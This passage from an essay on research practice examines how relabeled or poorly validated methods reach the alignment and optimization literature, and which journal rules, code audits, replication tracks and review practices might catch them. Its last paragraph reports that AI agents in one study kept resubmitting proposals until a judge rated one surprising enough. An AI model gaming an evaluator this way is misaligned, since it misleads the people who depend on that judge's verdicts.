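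A checker that agrees perfectly with experts' novelty ratings may still be bad at finding repeats, because the experts may not have looked for a precedent. Gupta and Pruthi told experts to search for overlap instead of asking for a general opinion of novelty, and found copying in 24% of 50 AI-written documents. With so few documents, the 95% interval would run from about 14% to 37% even if they were a random sample. The copied documents had passed the plagiarism detectors built into the systems that wrote them. In controlled experiments, automated detectors also did poorly at catching ideas that a language model had deliberately plagiarized. The 24% rate can't be applied to alignment papers written by people, who may know the literature better and have more to lose from copying.

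Beel (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, found that the AI Scientist's novelty check approved several well-established ideas as new, including micro-batching, which splits a batch of training examples into smaller pieces. This seems to conflict with the later test by Liu and colleagues, in which the same system's check caught every disguised paper. The most likely explanation is that they supplied a pool containing the matching older paper. In normal use the system has to find that paper itself, and if its search fails, it can miss a repeat even if it compares papers well. Liu and colleagues also used a newer language model.

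### Designing a census

A census would need a list of papers to sample from. In 2025 Arb Research processed every alignment paper on arXiv and every post on the Alignment Forum for its annual review of technical AI safety. The sample should come from that full collection rather than from the 800 or so links in the published review, which favor work its writers noticed. The review of benchmarks by Yu and colleagues is not a suitable model because its sample was not random. The next step would be to separate papers that propose a method from the rest. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, similarly gave papers that propose an algorithm their own label.

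Two coders would then search independently for precedents for each method. They could score the overlap on the five-point scale that Gupta and Pruthi used, and ask the earlier papers' authors to confirm close matches. At least one coder should come from a neighboring field, since older work may use other names for the same method. The coders should separately record whether the paper presents its procedure as new.

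The result would depend heavily on what counts as a repeat. Here are invented figures for a sample of 200 methods:

| Closest match | Methods | Rate if this row and those above count as repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Same procedure in every step | 12 | 6% |
| Trivial variant of an earlier procedure | 18 | 15% |
| Old procedure applied to a new safety problem | 40 | 35% |
| No close match | 130 | |

Most of the agents' methods for power seeking would probably belong in the third row, because they applied DPO to a new problem. Under the definition of relabeling, only the first two rows are repeats, so the rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%. For a sample of $n$ methods with an observed rate $\hat p$, a standard 95% interval is

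$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

which gives about 11% to 21%. With five repeats in a sample of 30, the interval would run from 7% to 34%, too wide to show whether repetition is a minor nuisance or a serious problem.

Searching for precedents by hand is slow, so researchers might want an automated checker to narrow the list. Suppose the checker catches 80% of repeats and wrongly flags 10% of the other methods.

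| | Repeats | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 153 |

Only 24 of the 41 flags (about 59%) are correct. If repeats made up 5% of the sample instead of 15%, only about 30% of the flags would be correct. The checker should therefore never be the only basis for accusing a paper of relabeling.

The share of methods flagged, 20.5%, also overstates the true rate. Researchers who know the checker's error rates can correct for this:

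$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false-flag rate}}{\text{catch rate}-\text{false-flag rate}}=\frac{0.205-0.10}{0.80-0.10}=0.15$$

But the correction is sensitive to those error rates. If the checker were assumed to wrongly flag 5% of other methods instead of 10%, the corrected estimate would be 21% instead of 15%. Error rates measured on small pools of papers would probably be too low for a search of the whole literature.

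It would be safer for experts to examine all 41 flagged methods and a random sample of the other 159. If they sampled 50, they would find about two of the six missed repeats on average, and could use that result to estimate how many repeats remain among the unsampled methods. Without the random sample, the census would tend to leave out old methods with the most unfamiliar new names, because checkers are most likely to miss those.

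## Editorial rules and review practices, and how they have worked

The longest-running attempt to stop relabeled methods before publication comes from optimization research, where one journal has had rules against them since 2015.

### Rules against repackaged optimizers

The Journal of Heuristics' *Policies on Heuristic Search* allows researchers to take inspiration from a metaphor but requires them to describe their method without it. They must call a solution a "solution", not a "harmony", "bat" or "country", and renaming existing concepts does not count as a contribution. They must also break the method into components, measure what each contributes through what amounts to an ablation, and connect the components to similar ones in earlier procedures.

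Other rules deal with weak validation. Authors must run statistically valid experiments, and must tune a method on one set of problems and test it on another. Anyone designing a method for one application should try general-purpose software first, and may not compare the new method only with other versions of itself. The editors also see no value in a finding that one procedure beat another if the authors can't explain why.

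By 2021, *Swarm Intelligence* and *ACM Transactions on Evolutionary Learning and Optimization* had adopted their own rules. In the 2022 open letter, Campelo, Aranha and colleagues asked every editor in the field to do the same, proposing that journals refuse papers on "novel" metaphor-based methods unless the authors meet four conditions.

| What authors must do | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| Present the method in standard optimization terms | Relabeling |
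| Show that it brings useful and novel concepts to the field | Relabeling |
| Give a sound scientific reason for the metaphor | Neither directly |
| Compare the method fairly with the best current ones, using current benchmarking practice | Weak validation |

The condition about the metaphor is probably the least useful, because biogeography-based optimization had a careful, well-motivated metaphor and was still very close to an older method.

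The Journal of Heuristics soon had to explain an exception to its policy, a paper published in August 2016 on a method called "Flying Elephants". Laguna (2016), in *Editor's Note on the MIC 2013 Special Issue*, wrote that the guest editors of that issue had not known about the policy, and took full responsibility. But Laguna considered the paper solid. It generalized and reinterpreted an existing technique called hyperbolic smoothing, and the method performed well on five classes of problems. The paper would probably have been accepted as a normal submission without the elephant metaphor. The episode shows that a rule can easily lapse when an editor hasn't heard of it, and that a ridiculous name is weak evidence of a worthless method.

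### Why the number of algorithms kept growing

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues, who had helped write the open letter, concluded in 2026 that the letter had not reversed the trend, despite more than 90 signatures. Dokeroglu, Canturk and Kucukyilmaz (2025) are much more sympathetic to the new algorithms, but they also see "no slowdown in sight". *A survey on pioneering metaheuristic algorithms between 2019 and 2024*, their paper, covers 158 new algorithms from those six years and leaves out many others.

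These totals don't show that the rules failed at the journals that adopted them. Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics*, describe adoption as slow and give only two examples of journals that now strongly discourage such papers. Nobody seems to have counted the metaphor-based papers in those journals before and after the change. The total might also have grown faster without the rules.

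The open letter points to the most likely explanation, that authors submitted their papers elsewhere. As optimization journals became stricter, some authors tried journals on the subject of the metaphor, such as a journal on animal behavior for an algorithm based on the mating of bats. Editors there usually notice that the paper is out of scope, but some don't, and their reviewers may know too little about optimization to recognize an old method. An author needs only one journal to accept the paper, so a few strict journals can keep these papers out of their own issues without much effect on the literature as a whole.

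New metaphor-based algorithms also still attract many citations. Harris hawks optimization, published in 2019, had 11,300 by November 2024, according to Dokeroglu and colleagues. The dung beetle optimizer and the coati optimization algorithm, both published in 2023, after the letter, already had 966 and 769. Some of these citations probably come from researchers testing metaphor-based algorithms mainly against each other, since each comparison adds a citation for the older algorithm. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues blame the pressure to publish work that merely looks novel, which a journal's submission rules do nothing to relieve.

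Some researchers object to the rules, arguing that rejecting inspiration from nature hinders creativity and discriminates against people who are more creative than analytical. Achary, Pillay and Jembere report this objection in *Towards Rigorous Foundations for Metaheuristic Research* and reply that mathematical descriptions guide creativity and make methods easier to communicate and reproduce. The objection would be serious against a ban on metaphors, but the Journal of Heuristics only requires authors to translate them. Translation doesn't always take advanced mathematics. For harmony search, it mostly means writing "set of solutions" instead of "harmony memory".

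### Checklists and released code

Machine-learning conferences rely more on disclosure. Many ask authors to complete a reproducibility checklist, which asks, for instance, whether they have released their code. The checklist takes authors little time, but reviewers rarely verify the answers because they are volunteers and don't have the hours needed to read someone else's code.

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues tried to automate that work in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Their AI system, AuditOwl, reads a paper and its code and looks for discrepancies. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from the main track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Of these papers, 87 had released code, but AuditOwl could find the code behind every result it traced for only 8.

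The system reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high in severity. Most involved missing code or a mismatch between the paper's description and what the code did. Eleven researchers then examined 120 of the findings and judged two to be wrong and another ten to be trivial, so the system's findings are usually justified. That check doesn't show how many problems the system missed. The figure of 8 papers may also be too low, if the system sometimes overlooked code that was there.

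An audit of this kind could have caught the difference between cuckoo search as its inventors described it and as they programmed it. But audits do little to detect relabeling, because code can match its description perfectly and still implement an old method. Shared code, as in Li's collection of 51 algorithms, helps more. If each method is a single function in a common program, anyone can compare two equivalent ones directly. However, an error in the common part, like Li's fault in the seeds, affects every method at once.

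### Required baselines

Editors could also require particular baselines, such as a prompt for papers on steering or a linear probe for papers on SAE probes. Optimization research offers some evidence that even a trivial baseline would catch some problems. Vermetten and colleagues ran 294 implementations of optimization algorithms, most of them from public libraries, on 24 standard functions in four sizes. Random search, which tries solutions at random, beat more than 30% of the implementations on one function, and some algorithms lost to it on every two-dimensional problem. Vermetten and colleagues suspect that those implementations were broken, and a comparison with random search is an easy way to check for such faults.

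Cuckoo search performed strongly in the same test, although critics had already traced it to evolution strategies. Requiring a baseline can therefore help detect weak validation but not relabeling.

The cost of meeting such requirements depends on the baseline, which matters because the usual objection is that they favor well-funded groups. A prompt or a linear probe costs almost nothing. Tuning a rival training method costs more but is still affordable at small scale. Li's roughly 240 runs cost about $3 each on average. At that price, trying every combination of six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for DPO, roughly the minimum range that Gorbatovski and colleagues used, would cost around $70.

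Those runs used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and Li's ranking of SimPO reversed between 1.5 and 7 billion. A reviewer who demanded the same tuning on models as large as a leading company's would shut out nearly every university. It seems fairer to require tuned baselines at whatever scale the authors used, and to limit their claims to that scale. Authors could also report how much tuning each method received, much as Lucic and colleagues recommended for GANs.

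### Replication challenges

Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at the ICLR conference in 2018. Participants picked a published paper and reported whether they could reproduce its results. University courses adopted the challenge as an exercise. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the difficulty was always that machine-learning researchers reward novelty, and a replication offers neither a new design nor a record result. So the organizers kept adding incentives, starting with journal publication, then poster sessions at NeurIPS and, in 2025, a conference of their own.

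In 2026 the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge became an official track at NeurIPS. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. Studies must first be accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that explicitly invites such work, and they don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. The challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers and a full day of talks and posters in Sydney on December 10.

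That is a small number compared with the literature it is meant to check. A separate NeurIPS track for journal articles has 88 papers this year, 64 of them from TMLR (NeurIPS, 2026), and the conference received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. The rules also allow checks only of claims published since 2025 in leading conferences and journals, so a study that only reran DPO from 2023 would not qualify, nor would a study of a method that had appeared only on a forum.

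Replication is good at exposing lucky runs and programming errors. It can miss an unfair comparison, because someone who faithfully repeats an experiment with an untuned baseline will get the same misleading gain. The track also welcomes studies that extend a result to new settings, and those could include a better baseline. Replication cannot detect relabeling, because an old method that works will work just as well under a new name.

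ISSRE, a conference on software reliability, has a track that accepts replications and short papers on sound ideas that failed while researchers were preparing an earlier publication (*Call for Papers*, 2026). A similar track in alignment research would give authors somewhere to publish ablations and rejected variants that didn't fit the story of the original paper.

### Publishing refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) went further in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. Their examples cover both relabeling and weak validation. A paper that won an award at the ICML conference in 2022 presented a way of training models without exposing private data. Carlini and colleagues responded that the method offered no more privacy than a naive baseline and did worse than a standard one. An award-winning paper from 2023 presented an optimizer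 that sets its own learning rate. Francesco Orabona argued that the paper's core contribution was eight years old and that stronger guarantees for similar algorithms already existed. Orabona also co-wrote the proposal, which doesn't include the other side's reply, so this example is better read as a dispute than as a proven case of relabeling.

Critics now have to use whatever channel they can find. One researcher discovered that a new optimizer had beaten only a badly tuned competing optimizer and reported this on Twitter, expecting no credit for a paper about it. ICLR lets anyone comment on submissions, but few people read the comments later. A critique in the online journal *Distill* has about 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized.

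Alignment researchers depend heavily on forum comments, which are fast, cost almost nothing and sometimes work very well. For example, a reader's question brought out the missing citation in the causal scrubbing post. But the founders of the Alignment Journal describe the feedback on such forums as "extremely uneven", often with no deep expert review except for the most popular work. If a relabeled method attracts little attention, probably no one who knows its predecessor will see it.

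In the proposed track, reviewers would judge whether a critique is correct, substantive, constructive and significant. The conference would link each critique to the original paper and probably invite that paper's authors to take part in the review. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that refutations can be wrong too. Critics of one defense against adversarial images (pictures altered to fool a classifier) reported that it was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Checking critiques carefully would also take time from the same overworked reviewers.

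The proposal has a more specific weakness for relabeling, because it would reject submissions that "solely challenge attribution errors". Weyland's proof about harmony search should still qualify, since it changes what to expect from the algorithm. A paper showing only that a method had appeared earlier under another name might not qualify, although readers would benefit from knowing the old name. The closest equivalent in 2026 is NeurIPS's reproducibility track. It requires reproducibility to be the central focus, so a critique of a method's novelty would fit there even less well.

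### Novelty requirements and the new alignment journal

Requiring novelty can encourage relabeling, even though it seems like a defense against it. If reviewers reject papers for applying a known method to a new problem, authors have a reason to present the method as new. The same reviewers are likely to turn away replications and useful syntheses. Kirsch, one of the researchers Schaeffer and colleagues mention, had to push back hard against reviewers' indifference to a replication even at TMLR.

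Some venues therefore put less weight on novelty. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) concentrates on technical correctness. In October it replaced its single yearly deadline with year-round submissions. One reason was that a conference has to assign all its reviewers at once, so their availability tends to matter more than their expertise. Matching papers to experts may do more against relabeling than any written rule, because reviewers can recognize a relabeled method only if they already know the original.

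*The Alignment Journal*, a new venue dedicated to alignment research, opened for submissions in October 2026 (announced in the journal by MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). Its editors look for correctness, insight and value to at least some alignment researchers. They don't require strict novelty, they accept synthesis that offers real insight, and they ask for more negative results, including refutations of published work.

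It also pays reviewers. Its founders planned to spend about $3,000 per paper, after a trial at a 2025 conference that cost about $850 per paper. They estimate that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so spending $3,000 on review would add 1.5% to 6%. That looks modest for research that safety decisions may depend on, but a journal without philanthropic funding would struggle to pay it.

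The Alignment Journal lists manuscripts publicly while they are under review, so that someone who recognizes an older version of a method can volunteer as a reviewer. It also publishes a reviewer's summary with each accepted paper. The journal plans for this summary to cover the paper's weaknesses and its relationship to earlier work, which readers of a conference paper normally have to figure out for themselves. But authors who can't accept the summary may withdraw the paper, in which case neither is published. They could then submit the paper elsewhere, and a reviewer's finding that the method is old might never become public.

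Much of the work discussed in earlier sections would fall outside the journal's scope. Its editors normally reject benchmark papers and "unprincipled training techniques evaluated primarily by performance" without review. A proof that two methods are equivalent would fit well, but a new variant of DPO with a higher score would not. The variant's inventors would presumably publish it elsewhere, as the inventors of animal-themed optimizers did with their work.

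It is too early to measure any effect. The Alignment Journal's site listed four papers under review that autumn, two of which still had no reviewers. One of the four is a critical survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI, the kind of synthesis that a strict novelty test might exclude.

### More papers than reviewers can check

Nearly all of these practices need expert time, and the number of papers is growing much faster than the number of experts. Schaeffer and colleagues report that submissions to NeurIPS rose about tenfold in less than ten years, and argue that the number of qualified reviewers has not kept pace. AI tools have since made papers easier to write.

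The people who assign papers at conferences increasingly struggle to find qualified reviewers. Even diligent reviewers have only a few weeks, and finding and proving a deep flaw usually takes much longer, in the experience of Schaeffer and colleagues. The founders of the Alignment Journal did not expect low-quality AI-written submissions to overwhelm it at launch, but thought they could become a bigger problem as it grew.

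AI can also do some of the checking. The Alignment Journal's founders considered giving reviewers a report from a specialized AI service, which would take about half an hour and cost $30 to $50 per paper. In a later post, the journal wrote that editors face unfiltered submissions at the first screening. A cheap automated check might be most useful there, as long as an editor looks at the evidence before rejecting anything.

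Authors can use the same tools before they submit, and Iversen and colleagues designed AuditOwl partly for that purpose. This helps with code, because an author who wants to pass the audit has to fix real discrepancies. Novelty checks are easier to game, because an author could reword an old method until the checker no longer recognized it. Similarly, the AI agents in Chen and colleagues' study could keep submitting proposals until a judge found one surprising enough.
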